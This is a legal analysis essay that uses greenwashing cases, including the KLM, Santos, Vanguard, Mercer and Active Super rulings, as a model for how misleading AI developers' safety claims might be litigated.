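# Greenwashing litigation against net-zero and ESG claims as a model for AI safety claims

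## What greenwashing and safety-washing suits have to prove

Greenwashing litigation is the body of cases in which consumers, investors, campaigners and regulators accuse companies of giving a misleading picture of their environmental or ethical performance. It has grown quickly since about 2020, with mixed results. In the Netherlands, the Amsterdam Court (2024) found 15 of the airline KLM's advertisements misleading. In Australia, the judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited* (2026) found nothing misleading in the gas producer Santos's plan to reach net zero emissions by 2040, though the claimant has appealed. (Net zero means that removals balance whatever greenhouse gases remain. Many companies plan to get there partly with offsets, which are payments for emission cuts or tree planting elsewhere.)

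KLM and Santos had both told their audiences that they were on the way to a cleaner future, but KLM lost in court and Santos won. The reasons matter for AI developers, who now talk about safety much as airlines and gas producers talk about climate. They report the tests they have run, call themselves responsible, and promise to hold back models that turn out to be too dangerous. If such a statement misleads people, the developer might lose under the same law as KLM, or might win as Santos did.

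### Greenwashing, safety-washing and AI washing

Justice Markovic began her judgment in the Santos case by defining greenwashing as making a company or its products "appear more environmentally friendly, sustainable or ethical than they are in fact". The word "ethical" extends the definition to investment funds that advertise an ESG screen (a rule that excludes certain companies, such as coal or tobacco producers) but hold those companies anyway. The European Commission's guidance, which the Amsterdam Court used in the KLM case, also covers environmental claims that nobody can verify. Under that guidance, a company can greenwash with a true statement if it has no evidence for it.

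Safety-washing means giving a misleading picture of how safe an AI system is, or of how seriously its developer treats safety. The term, modelled on greenwashing, was in use by early 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum and its sister site LessWrong, where many people who worry about severe risks from AI write. Writers there typically suspected that a company might heavily publicize its safety team but give it little power, or might pick whichever idea of safety was easiest to satisfy.

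Forum members objected early on that anyone can look up a factory's emissions, but nobody has settled what the right approach to AI safety is. Accusations of safety-washing can therefore easily be used to attack people whose approach one dislikes. A team that works on biased or hateful output may quite reasonably call this safety work, even if its critics care only about catastrophes. I think the objection is a good one, and it also applies in court, because a judge is no better able than the forum to identify the correct theory of AI safety. A claimant therefore has a stronger case when attacking a checkable statement, such as "we tested this model for that risk before release", than when arguing about what safety requires.

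Machine-learning researchers use "safetywashing", usually as one word, in a different sense, to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. If scores on a supposed safety benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) rise with general ability across many models, a high score mainly shows that a model is more capable. This criticism of what the test measures becomes a legal matter only when a company presents the score to customers or investors as proof that its product is safe.

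Protzmann's *AI Washing and the Law* defines AI washing as exaggerating or misrepresenting what a product's AI can do. Protzmann is an attorney at the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertising, which questioned Apple's use of "Available Now" for AI features it had not yet released. The term also covers false claims by companies that they use AI at all. According to *AI Washing*, a guide from CEB, a California publisher that trains lawyers, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 in 2024 to settle charges that they had advertised using AI in ways they did not.

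Regulators have moved faster on AI washing than on safety-washing, partly because it is easier to check whether a feature exists than whether a model is safe. Some statements belong to both categories. One of CEB's examples of a factual claim is that a product "eliminates the need for human review". The seller may use this claim to advertise the product's capability, but a hospital or law firm will read it as a claim about risk.

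### The questions a court asks

Courts in Europe, Australia and the United States ask much the same questions in misleading-statement cases, although they differ on who has to prove what. Australia has the tidiest version. Following a 2023 decision of its highest court, a judge identifies precisely what the company did, checks that it did so in trade or commerce, works out what meaning the conduct conveyed, and asks whether that meaning was misleading or likely to mislead.

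A company's representation is what it conveys, which can come from images and omissions as well as words. The Commission's guidance covers pictures of trees and rainforests, and green or blue backgrounds. In Santos, the Federal Court of Australia said that silence alone is unlikely to be enough, but that a company misleads by silence where the circumstances would lead people to expect disclosure. The claimant still has to identify each representation it challenges. KLM's opponents listed 19 advertisements, and the Amsterdam Court declined to rule on "similar" ones that nobody had put before it.

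Judges interpret a claim as a notional member of its target audience would, not as the company intended it or as the most suspicious reader might take it. In EU consumer law, this reader is the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. A court may expect this consumer to look up further information, but not always to piece it together from several places. In Australia, the reader is an ordinary and reasonable member of the group the company addressed, and such members may have a range of reasonable reactions. The same sentence can therefore mislead a holidaymaker but not a shareholder. ESG funds, airlines and AI developers all address several audiences at once, so much of the dispute in these cases is over which audience a claim was addressed to.

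The next question is whether the statement was false or lacked support. Under the Dutch version of EU law, the trader has to prove that its information is correct, so a company without substantiation (the evidence it must hold to support a claim) can lose even if the claimant never shows the claim to be false. In Australia the burden of proof is normally on the claimant, with an exception for statements about the future. Courts there treat a prediction or promise as misleading if the company lacked reasonable grounds for it, meaning a factual basis that would have satisfied a reasonable person at the time. They presume that the company had no such grounds until it puts forward some evidence that it did. A prediction made without reasonable grounds is still misleading if it later comes true.

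Some praise is too vague to test. Lawyers call it puffery, and the law assumes that nobody relies on it. CEB gives "innovative" and "groundbreaking" as examples, and contrasts them with a statement that a system is 98% accurate, which someone can check. A court can treat "safe" or "sustainable" as either puffery or a testable claim, and a suit can depend heavily on which it chooses.

The statement must usually also have mattered, a requirement lawyers call materiality. Under EU law, the test is whether the statement might have led the average consumer to make a different buying decision. This test is not demanding in practice. The Amsterdam Court found such an effect sufficiently plausible, given how much consumers now care about climate, and did not require any passenger to testify. Under American securities law, the test is whether a reasonable investor would have considered the matter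 important. The Australian test is how likely the statement was to mislead. Australia's general ban requires only a real chance of this, while a narrower ban on misleading the public about the nature or characteristics of goods requires an actual probability.

Who may sue and what they can seek vary more than the other elements of these cases. A campaigning foundation sued KLM under a Dutch statute on collective claims. The claimant against Santos was a non-profit shareholder that sought declarations and an injunction but no damages. Depending on the statute, a court can declare a statement unlawful, forbid the company to repeat it, order a correction, award compensation or impose a civil penalty (a sum paid to the state without a criminal conviction). It can also order the loser to pay the winner's legal costs. The Santos claimant faced such an order after 15 days of hearings, which may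 deter campaigners with small budgets.

### The statutes, and where intent comes in

Six bodies of law do most of the work in the cases that follow.

| Law | What it forbids | Who usually sues | Must the claimant prove intent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading statements and omissions by businesses to consumers; each member state has its own version | Consumer authorities and groups, and in some countries competitors | No |
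| Australian Consumer Law | Misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce | The consumer regulator, competitors, campaign groups, individuals | No |
| ASIC Act (Australia) | Similar conduct in financial services, including investment funds | Mainly ASIC, the financial regulator | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No |
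| US state consumer statutes | Deceptive practices and false advertising, with rules that differ by state | State attorneys general and consumers, who often must show a loss | Usually not |
| US securities law | False statements and misleading half-truths to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors who bought or sold | Often |

Australia's Corporations Act applies a similar ban to financial products such as shares, which is how the Santos case came to involve investors.

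Consumer law mostly doesn't require proof of intent, because its purpose is to protect the audience, and a sincere mistake can mislead a buyer as much as a lie can. In Australia the claimant need not prove that the company meant to deceive, or that it deceived anyone. An executive who sincerely but wrongly claims that a model is safe, or that a fund holds no coal, can therefore still break the law.

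Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, investors have to show that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless about the truth. They have to set out facts that support a strong inference of that state of mind before they can demand the company's internal documents, so they often need a whistleblower, a leak or somebody else's investigation. But investors who sue over a false statement in the documents for a public share offering generally do not have to prove intent, and the SEC can bring some charges for negligence.

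### Safety frameworks

Many of the statements that could lead to a safety-washing suit appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers of the most capable AI models describe how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. A model that reaches High must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it, and a model that reaches Critical must have them during development as well. OpenAI allows itself to adjust these requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

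A lawyer would want to assess each sentence of such a document separately. An account of tests already done is a statement of fact, "sufficiently" expresses OpenAI's own judgement, and the rule about release is a promise with an escape clause. The nearest climate equivalent is a corporate net-zero plan, which is also long, technical and full of conditions, and also reaches people who will read only the headline.

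### How often claimants win

The best overall count of "climate-washing" cases is in Setzer and Higham (2026), *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, the yearly review from the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics. They found at least 226 cases from 2015 to 2025, 31 of them new in 2025. Claimants had won more than 65% of the cases with a recorded outcome. New filings are slowing, which may be because of the political backlash against ESG or because companies have grown more careful. Setzer and Higham do not claim to know which.

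The 65% needs some care because Setzer and Higham do not say whether neutral cases count towards it. They sort cases into positive, negative, open and neutral, and often use "neutral" for settlements. The choice could make a large difference. If 100 cases had ended in 52 wins, 28 losses and 20 settlements (invented figures), claimants would have won 65% of the cases with a clear winner but only 52% of the total. Setzer and Higham also state no rule for partial wins. The KLM claimant succeeded on 15 of 19 advertisements but got no injunction, a result that fits none of the four categories.

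Some of the wins are also provisional. In *Global trends in climate change litigation*, Setzer and Higham (2026) explain that they may count a case as a win once a court makes a favourable procedural ruling, such as allowing it to proceed, and that they reclassify it if an appeal goes the other way. The classification of Santos could also still change.

The category is both broader and narrower than corporate greenwashing. It includes cases against governments, cases about campaigns to discredit climate science, and complaints to regulators that never reached a court, but it excludes ethical claims unrelated to climate. Outcomes also vary widely around the average. Setzer and Higham report notable successes for European cases under consumer law, while American class actions over green claims about particular products have typically failed.

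## False statements about current practice: the Mercer, Vanguard and Active Super cases

In the simplest greenwashing cases, a company says it does something now, and its own records show that it does not. For instance, a fund manager advertises an ESG screen, but the fund's holdings include companies the screen should have kept out.

A claimant has relatively little to prove in such a case. The claimant must show that what the company said didn't match what it did, and the evidence for both comes from the company. Nobody has to settle what ethical investing requires or predict whether a company will meet a target in 2040. The main difficulty is getting the records, which is easier for a regulator. ASIC, the Australian financial regulator, can demand documents by written notice.

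ASIC has sued three fund managers on this theory and won penalties of A$11.3 million from Mercer, A$12.9 million from Vanguard and A$10.5 million from the pension fund Active Super. (Dollar amounts below are Australian unless marked US.) Mercer and Vanguard admitted most or all of what ASIC alleged, but Active Super disputed nearly everything.

### Vanguard's "ethically conscious" bond fund

In August 2018 Vanguard Investments Australia, part of one of the world's largest fund managers, launched the Ethically Conscious Global Aggregate Bond Index Fund. The fund followed an index that the data company Bloomberg had built for it. MSCI, a research firm, screened the index for issuers involved in fossil fuels, alcohol, tobacco, gambling, weapons, nuclear power and adult entertainment. By February 2021 the fund had 959 investors and held almost $1.1 billion in bonds.

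Bonds that MSCI had never screened made up 46% of the holdings by number and 74% by value. The liability judgment, the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd* (2024), reproduces figures that Vanguard itself gave ASIC:

| Type of bond | Value held | Value unscreened | Share unscreened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treasuries (issued by governments) | $598m | $598m | 100% |
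| Government-related | $149m | $84m | 56% |
| Securitised (backed by pools of loans) | $135m | $110m | 82% |
| Corporate | $207m | $13m | 6% |
| All bonds | $1,088m | $805m | 74% |

Even among companies, the screen had gaps. MSCI generally researched only those listed on a stock exchange. Where several related companies shared a stock exchange code, it checked the one with the most debt and applied the result to the others. From July 2020, the fossil fuel screen also missed companies that earned money from transporting thermal coal or exploring for it. The fund held at least 23 bonds from 12 issuers that did not meet the fund's criteria.

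Vanguard's media release, an interview on YouTube and a presentation to fund managers gave the impression that the screen covered every bond. Its 12 product disclosure statements (the formal documents that tell investors what they are buying) and most of its website said only that the index excluded *companies* in the listed industries. Both claims were false, but the second was much closer to the truth, because about three quarters of the unscreened value was treasuries, which the product documents had never claimed to screen. The 74% figure, which ASIC and the press quoted widely, is therefore a fair measure of the error in the media release, but it greatly overstates the error in the narrower claim about companies.

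Vanguard found the problem itself. Its head of risk learned on 15 February 2021 that the product documents were inaccurate, and trading in the fund's listed units stopped the same day. Vanguard began issuing corrected documents two days later and reported itself to ASIC. When ASIC sued in 2023, Vanguard admitted most of the allegations.

O'Bryan (2024), in the penalty judgment *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)*, uses emails that ASIC obtained to trace what one senior product manager knew. In July 2018 MSCI told her that its screens did not apply to treasury, sovereign or securitised bonds. In August an industry body that was considering the fund for certification warned Vanguard that the screen covered only 15 or 16% of the fund. A colleague replied that the true figure was 48%, but that was much too high. In October she asked Bloomberg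 to correct a fact sheet that wrongly suggested the screen covered treasuries. Yet in an interview published that December she said that the bond fund used the same screening method as Vanguard's ethical share fund.

O'Bryan found that Vanguard had made the statements in the media release, the interview and the presentation with reckless disregard for their accuracy, because it put marketing the fund ahead of describing it correctly. He did not find recklessness in the product documents or on the website. Vanguard had taken more care there, and ASIC had not shown that anyone responsible knew about the gaps in company screening. Both sides agreed that Vanguard had not intended to break the law. InvestorDaily's *Vanguard slapped with $12.9m fine over misleading ESG claims* (2024) quotes the company's apology for errors "which were unintentional". That description is accurate but omits the finding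 of recklessness.

### The argument ASIC lost

ASIC went beyond Vanguard's admissions and argued that the product documents and website, like the media release, had told investors that the screen covered every bond. This was the only real dispute about liability, and the court heard it separately in March 2024.

The product documents listed four kinds of bond in the index (government, government-related, corporate and securitised) and stated that the index excluded "companies" with significant business in specified industries. ASIC argued that an ordinary investor would take "companies" to mean all the issuers of these bonds. It pointed to the fund's name, to a line recommending the fund to people who wanted an "ethically conscious screen", and to Bloomberg's fact sheet, which did suggest that the screen covered every issuer.

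O'Bryan rejected these arguments. He found that the documents distinguished between what the index contained and what it screened, and that an ordinary reader would notice the difference. The fact sheet was misleading, but Bloomberg had written it, and ASIC had not alleged that Vanguard adopted it as its own. The media release could not change what the product documents meant. An investor who read both might be confused, but under Australian law, causing confusion is not enough to make a statement misleading.

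Because ASIC lost, O'Bryan ordered it to pay Vanguard's costs for that hearing, while Vanguard paid ASIC's costs for the rest of the case. The loss shows how much one accurate noun, in this case "companies", can help a defendant. The word did not fully protect the product documents, though, because the screen had missed some companies too. Vanguard had also admitted that it misled people by presenting the fund as an ethically conscious investment at all.

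### How the court set the penalty

Australian courts impose civil penalties mainly to deter the company and others from similar breaches. Under the ASIC Act, a judge must consider the nature and extent of the breach, any loss it caused, the circumstances, and whether a court has previously found the company engaged in similar conduct. Judges also look at how deliberate the breach was, how senior the people involved were, the size of the company, and whether it cooperated. They normally use the statutory maximum as a yardstick.

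The maximum penalty was too high to be a useful guide in Vanguard's case. A company commits a separate breach each time a potential investor sees the misleading statement. The maximum per breach was $2.1 million for statements that Vanguard first made in 2018, and about $25.6 million, a tenth of the company's annual turnover, for the product documents of July 2020. Visitors opened the fund's web page about 10,663 times during the relevant period. At $2.1 million a view, the maximum for that page alone would be roughly $22 billion, while the company's income was about $300 million a year. O'Bryan called the maximum "so high as to be practically meaningless" and relied on the other factors.

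He then grouped the thousands of breaches into five "courses of conduct", one for each medium, to avoid punishing the same wrong repeatedly. ASIC had also proposed a sum for each of the five, then taken 10% off the total under the "totality" principle, a final check that the combined penalties are not excessive.

| Where Vanguard made the statements | ASIC asked for | Court, before discount | Court ordered |
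| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 product disclosure statements | $18m | $12m | $9m |
| Media release | $2m | $1.6m | $1.2m |
| Website | $2m | $1.6m | $1.2m |
| YouTube interview | $1m | $1m | $0.75m |
| Presentation | $1m | $1m | $0.75m |
| Total | $24m, less 10% = $21.6m | $17.2m | $12.9m |

The $12.9 million the court ordered already includes a 25% discount for cooperation. The column before the ordered sums shows each penalty without the discount (for example, 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12). O'Bryan evidently started from the same figure as ASIC for the interview and the presentation. They disagreed mostly about the product documents.

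The largest penalty was thus for documents that Vanguard had prepared with some care, while the three reckless statements together cost it only $2.7 million. O'Bryan did not explain how he divided the total penalty. The number of product documents and the much higher maximum penalty for the six issued in 2020 may have influenced him.

Vanguard had proposed between $9 million and $11.25 million, including the 25% discount. *Unintended ESG and Greenwashing risk for funds*, by Hall & Wilcox, the law firm that acted for Vanguard, described the result as a setback for ASIC because it was much closer to Vanguard's range than to ASIC's $21.6 million. The final sum was closer, but a good part of the gap came from the discount for Vanguard's cooperation, which a company that had hidden the problem could not have counted on.

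ASIC argued that investors had lost the chance to invest according to their values, and O'Bryan agreed that this was a harm. ASIC did not allege that any investor had lost money. Vanguard replied that investors could not have cared very much, because there was no noticeable rush to leave the fund after it published the corrections. O'Bryan was not persuaded, because someone deciding whether to sell also thinks about tax and how the fund has performed since they bought, so staying in the fund is weak evidence of why they invested. ASIC also pointed out that the fund charged 0.26% a year when a comparable ordinary fund charged 0.20%, but O'Bryan would not assume without evidence that investors were paying the difference for ethical reasons.

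Vanguard earned about $1 million in revenue from the fund between 2018 and 2020, and lost money on it each year. The penalty was more than 12 times that revenue and about equal to the whole company's profit for 2019. O'Bryan also made Vanguard display a notice headed "Notification of Misconduct" on its website for a year.

### Mercer and Active Super

Mercer runs a superannuation fund, the Australian form of workplace pension. It offered members seven "Sustainable Plus" options and, according to Moray & Agnew's *Federal Court rules on ASIC's first landmark greenwashing case*, promoted them as suitable for people "deeply committed to sustainability". Mercer said these options excluded companies involved in alcohol, gambling and carbon-intensive fossil fuels. ASIC counted 15 fossil fuel companies, 15 alcohol producers and 19 gambling companies among their investments, including BHP, Heineken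 and Crown Resorts.

Mercer admitted the breaches and agreed to an $11.3 million penalty with ASIC, which the court approved in August 2024. Mercer also paid $200,000 towards ASIC's costs. Capital Brief's *Mercer Superannuation to pay $11.3m in ASIC greenwashing case* reports that Justice Horan blamed Mercer's failure to set up adequate systems for checking its ESG claims and enforcing the exclusions it advertised. Because Mercer contested nothing, the case offers little guidance on the limits of the theory.

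Active Super is the most useful of the three cases for that. The fund managed about $13.5 billion for some 89,000 members. Its website had a diagram that sorted investments by ESG risk under the question "Are we in? Or out?". The diagram marked wind farms "Yes", energy companies moving towards net zero "Yes, But", and tobacco, nuclear weapons and gambling "No Way". Elsewhere the fund said it eliminated investments in oil tar sands and would not invest in companies that made a third or more of their revenue from coal mining. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it told members that Russia was "out".

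Active Super's holdings at the time included the casino operator SkyCity and the betting company PointsBet, the coal miners Whitehaven and Coronado, the oil companies Shell and ConocoPhillips, and the Russian companies Gazprom and Sberbank. The fund's trustee, LGSS, did not deny that the fund had some form of exposure to these companies, but it denied having told anyone that the fund would have none.

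Among its many defences in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v LGSS Pty Ltd*, LGSS argued that the law did not apply because, as a not-for-profit trustee, it was not acting "in trade or commerce". O'Callaghan (2024) replied that a fund trying to attract and keep members plainly was. LGSS also argued that members would read its promises together with its Sustainable and Responsible Investment Policy, which contained exceptions and was two clicks away from any page of the website. O'Callaghan thought that someone who had read "No way" would have no reason to look for exceptions, particularly as no footnote or asterisk indicated any.

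Active Super held many of the shares through pooled funds run by outside managers, and LGSS argued that members would not regard these as Active Super's own investments. O'Callaghan disagreed, because the fund had never drawn that distinction in its promises. LGSS also claimed to have offset some holdings by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them to gain if the price falls. O'Callaghan could not see how short selling made a false statement true, and LGSS's own witness accepted that the fund had still collected the income from the shares.

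Active Super had only about 0.1% of its assets in Russian investments, and it had told members that its outside managers had started selling them. Its claim that Russia was "out" was still misleading, which shows that a fund that uses absolute words can break the law with a very small holding.

ASIC lost its tobacco claim. The five companies it had identified supplied packaging to cigarette makers among many other customers, and earned between 1.5% and 11% of their revenue from doing so. O'Callaghan said an ordinary member would call them packaging companies. LGSS made a similar argument about Jumbo, which sells lottery tickets online, but failed because a lottery is gambling in ordinary English. Both times, O'Callaghan asked how members would use the word and set aside the technical definitions of MSCI, the research firm that had also screened Vanguard's index.

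In March 2025 he ordered LGSS to pay $10.5 million and all of ASIC's costs. ASIC's *Active Super ordered to pay $10.5 million penalty* (2025) quotes his reasons, including that LGSS never explained how the false statements had come about and that it ran "a host of contrived arguments" at trial. The three cases differed in the size of the companies, the number of statements and much else, so the fact that LGSS fought hardest and paid the smallest penalty does not show that fighting a case reduces the penalty.

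The deterrent effect is also open to question. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v LGSS Pty Ltd (No 3)*, O'Callaghan (2025) required LGSS to send a notice to its members, whom it had misled. The notice stated that insurance would cover the penalty, but that the insurance money would create a tax bill, which might have to come out of members' savings.

### When the screen works badly

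Each of the three companies had some kind of exclusion in place, but it covered less than the company claimed or let through investments it was supposed to exclude. A company in that position will naturally argue that its process was reasonable and that no process is perfect.

Active Super's investment in PointsBet was a good test of this defence. The fund bought the shares in June 2020. It took its list of banned companies from MSCI's data, and MSCI's report for that year did not mention PointsBet. The next report, in July 2021, showed that the company might make all its revenue from gambling. Staff reviewed the data, a committee approved the ban in September, and the fund had sold the shares by late December. LGSS presented this as evidence that its screening system worked.

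O'Callaghan held that neither LGSS's efforts to avoid gambling companies nor its reliance on a respected data provider excused the false statement. LGSS had told members that it did not invest in gambling companies, rather than that it would do its best to avoid them, and it invested in them for about 18 months.

As a fallback, LGSS argued that "will not invest" was a statement about the future, which is lawful if the speaker has reasonable grounds for it. It called three witnesses to describe its screening process, but none of them explained why the fund had made each statement, or on what basis. O'Callaghan held that LGSS had therefore offered no evidence of its grounds. A company that thinks its process is sound can still be unable to defend a claim if nobody can say how the people who wrote the claim relied on that process.

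A company that advertises an imperfect screen has to disclose its limits alongside the claim. Active Super did this once, in an investment policy that said the fund would not invest in Russia but warned on the same page that it could not always avoid indirect holdings through pooled funds. O'Callaghan found that statement lawful, but not the unqualified versions elsewhere. The same warning did not make the policy's statement on coal lawful, because the fund had held shares in Coronado directly for six months in 2021.

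Vanguard took the same approach in its corrected documents of February 2021. It told investors that the screen did not review government bonds, securitised bonds or unlisted companies, and that the fund might still hold bonds from such issuers. A fund that says "We exclude gambling companies" promises a result, but it can instead describe its procedure by saying "Once a year we exclude the companies that our data provider lists as gambling companies". A claimant would then probably have to show that the fund had not followed that procedure.

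A fund that accurately describes a very weak screen might still mislead people by calling itself "ethically conscious". Vanguard conceded that its own use of the phrase was misleading, so no judge had to decide how much of a fund must pass a screen for the name to be fair.

In these cases, the quality of a company's processes affected the size of its penalty more than whether it was found liable. Justice O'Bryan found that Vanguard had taken some care and so had not been reckless, and he gave it credit for the checks it introduced afterwards. Justice Horan counted poor systems against Mercer, and Justice O'Callaghan did the same with Active Super.

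### American settlements and the German fine

In the United States, the SEC pursued fund managers on much the same theory. In May 2022 BNY Mellon's investment adviser paid US$1.5 million because it had stated or implied that every investment in certain funds had undergone an ESG quality review, when some had not. In September 2023 the American arm of the German fund manager DWS paid US$19 million because it had told clients that it followed a policy of building ESG factors into its research, but had failed to put parts of that policy into practice.

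In November 2024, Invesco settled a case for US$17.5 million over its claim that between 70% and 94% of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated". That figure included large index-tracking funds that did not consider ESG factors when choosing investments, and Invesco had no written definition of "ESG integrated".

In November 2022, Goldman Sachs's asset management business paid US$4 million over SEC charges that it had lacked written procedures for its ESG research and, once it had them, had not followed them consistently. The SEC did not charge it with making a false statement. American investment advisers must adopt and carry out written procedures designed to prevent breaches of the law, so the SEC can penalize a badly run process without proving that anyone described it wrongly. In the three Australian cases, ASIC had to find a misleading statement.

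The SEC relied on rules that require proof only of negligence, and all four firms settled without admitting or denying its findings. The settlements therefore show what the SEC was willing to allege and the firms were willing to pay. They are weaker evidence of the law than Active Super, where a judge heard the defences and gave reasons for rejecting them.

DWS paid a second penalty, this time in Germany, after Frankfurt prosecutors fined it €25 million over its advertising in April 2025. DWS accepted the fine and conceded that its marketing had sometimes been exuberant. The prosecutors objected to the firm's claims that it was a "leader" in ESG and that ESG was an integral part of its "DNA". They concluded that neither claim matched reality, even though such claims can't be checked against a list of holdings.

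## Vague words such as "sustainable" and "responsible": the KLM ruling

DWS's claim to be an ESG "leader" was too vague for a list of its holdings to disprove, and much environmental advertising is similar. An airline that promises "a more sustainable future" names no quantity, date or product, so a claimant can't win by finding a contrary figure in the company's files. European courts have still held companies liable for such words, reasoning that a general word of praise misleads people if the company doesn't explain what it means by the word or can't support that meaning.

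The puffery defence excuses vague words on the assumption that nobody relies on them. Under the European theory, the same vagueness makes them misleading, because customers are assumed to supply a favourable meaning of their own, perhaps that the flight does little or no harm. The airline then profits from that belief without having stated it.

In a case about palm oil, Hamburg's regional court held that strict rules apply to "sustainable" if the word leads the public to expect a product that is at least relatively sustainable, but not if it is a general appeal without informative content (LG Hamburg, 2026). The court wanted strict rules because sustainability claims have a strong emotional pull, while the word has no clear meaning and usually sums up very complicated facts. It treated the lack of a clear meaning as a reason to demand an explanation, whereas under the puffery defence this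 would help the seller.

Companies would be unlikely to pay to advertise a word like "sustainable" if customers ignored it, which favours the European assumption. Advertising alone doesn't settle the question, because cafés also pay to call their coffee the best in town, but customers can check that claim by tasting the coffee. Passengers can't measure what a flight emits, so they depend on the airline for the facts.

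### How a climate foundation came to sue over advertising

Fossielvrij is a Dutch foundation that presses universities, pension funds and others to cut ties with fossil fuel companies. It sued KLM in July 2022 with support from the environmental law charity ClientEarth. According to Osborne Clarke's *District Court of Amsterdam declares green claims of KLM misleading and unlawful* (2024), this was the first Dutch greenwashing class action. Thirteen of the 19 statements at issue came from KLM's "Fly Responsibly" campaign. Three promoted CO2ZERO, an optional payment towards tree planting or alternative fuel, and three belonged to a two-week price promotion called Real Deal Days.

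KLM first tried to stop the case by arguing that Fossielvrij was the wrong claimant. It said the foundation was known for fighting climate change, not for defending misled consumers, and hadn't shown that everyone in the Netherlands accepted it as their representative. The Amsterdam District Court rejected both arguments in an interim judgment (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2023). The Dutch statute sets lighter conditions for a foundation that sues for an idealistic purpose and gives up any claim to damages. Such a foundation doesn't have to identify its supporters one by one, but it must adequately represent the people it speaks for. Fossielvrij's articles of association listed opposing misleading statements by the fossil industry among its activities. It could also point to its part in an earlier climate case against Shell and to support from groups such as Greenpeace.

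KLM had withdrawn the advertisements by the final hearing and argued that this left nothing to decide. The District Court of Amsterdam (2024) disagreed, because KLM still maintained that the advertisements had been lawful and Fossielvrij had a legitimate interest in finding out whether they were.

### The test the court used

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no specific rules on environmental claims, so the court applied its general ban on misleading consumers, using guidance that the European Commission issued at the end of 2021. Under the guidance, an environmental claim can mislead if it makes vague, general statements of benefit without properly substantiating them or saying which aspect of the product they concern. The Commission's examples include "green", "eco", "climate-friendly" and "sustainable". The guidance is stricter about "conscious" and "responsible", which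 may mislead even when qualified because they can refer to social or economic conditions as well as the environment.

The court also took guidance from the Dutch consumer regulator, the ACM, which tells companies to make specific and complete claims, support them with facts, keep those facts up to date, and describe future ambitions in concrete, measurable terms. Under the Dutch advertising industry's own code, the more absolute a claim is, the more evidence it needs.

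The court said that KLM could still advertise flights, describe its ambitions and use the word "sustainable", provided it made clear what it meant in each case. KLM also did not have to warn people that flying is not sustainable today.

### The statements that failed

A poster at Schiphol airport showed a child on a swing in front of sky, water and mountains, and invited travellers to join KLM in creating "a more sustainable future". A campaign video used similar words. KLM argued that anyone would recognise this as an ambition, and that the campaign repeatedly admitted that aviation was far from sustainable. But the wording went beyond an ambition, because it said that KLM and its customers were moving towards this future together, without explaining how a flight with KLM contributed to it. The court held that further information on the campaign website did not fix the problem, and that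 the scenery on the poster made it worse.

On the same website, KLM said it was committed to the goals of the Paris climate agreement. The court thought this could only mean that KLM had aligned its own targets with the agreement, which suggested that those targets were achievable. But KLM had not set out in concrete and measurable terms how it would achieve them. By 2023 it did have a plan to cut total emissions by 12% between 2019 and 2030, and the Science Based Targets initiative had validated its targets. The court did not regard KLM's work with the initiative as decisive, because KLM had not based any specific claim on the validation.

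ClientEarth (2024) says this part of the ruling found KLM's claims of commitment to the Paris goals illegal. That is accurate for the advertisement, but the court did not find that KLM's business was incompatible with the Paris Agreement. Fossielvrij had argued that the only sustainable thing an airline could do was fly less, and the court said it could not fault an airline for not planning to. The judges could rule against KLM without deciding how much flying is sustainable, because the claims were vague and poorly supported.

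The hardest statement to judge is the one about "sustainable aviation fuel", which airlines buy from producers who make it from sources such as used cooking oil. KLM's heading called it "a promising solution". Underneath, KLM openly acknowledged that the fuel covered about 0.1% of the industry's consumption and less than 1% of its own, cost at least two to three times as much as ordinary jet fuel, and had so far produced only small reductions in emissions. The court still found the statement misleading because "sustainable" was too absolute and the caveats did not do enough to correct such a confident heading. A reader who read past the heading would have learned most of what the court considered important, so the court gave a lot of weight to first impressions.

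Elsewhere KLM claimed that the fuel cut emissions by "at least 75%" compared with fossil fuel. This claim was precise, but it still failed because KLM had not sufficiently substantiated it. Even if the figure is right, the saving on an actual flight is much smaller. KLM said that the fuel made up 0.5% of the fuel mix on its flights from Amsterdam, and 75% of 0.5% is less than 0.4%.

KLM also announced the first passenger flight on synthetic kerosene as "an important milestone" and a major step towards a sustainable future for aviation. The flight did take place, but KLM explained at the hearing that it had been an experiment, that no passenger flight had used the fuel since, and that it had none planned. Because readers of the advertisement could not have known this, the court held that the announcement, though true about the flight itself, had misled them about what would follow.

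The court ruled against CO2ZERO mainly because of its name, which it found suggested that customers could contribute meaningfully to zero emissions, or even cancel the effects of their own flight, by making a small payment. Planted trees may not remain standing, and the court saw no direct link between a customer's payment and the effect of that customer's flight. KLM stated in one version of the text that tree planting left the flight's direct emissions unchanged, but this did not correct the impression given by "zero" in the name. KLM had also listed offsets among the measures that would reduce its emissions, which was false because an offset at best compensates for emissions that have already happened.

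### The four statements that survived

The court rejected Fossielvrij's challenge to KLM's chart of its emissions from 2005 to 2020. The figures supported the caption, which said that emissions had been falling steadily, and Fossielvrij had not adequately explained what was wrong with the chart. The court also rejected the challenge to a passage about making business trips more sustainable, but without considering whether it was misleading, because the passage addressed companies and the statute protects only consumers.

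In the other two, the court found no claim at all about KLM or its products. In one, KLM told readers that if they did decide to fly, there were always ways to reduce their environmental impact. In the other, it called on airlines, manufacturers and other businesses to work together and "fly responsibly". These come closest to the general appeals that the Hamburg court exempted. But "reduce your impact" was unlawful when KLM printed it beside the CO2ZERO name and a picture of an aircraft surrounded by green leaves, because there KLM was using the phrase to sell something.

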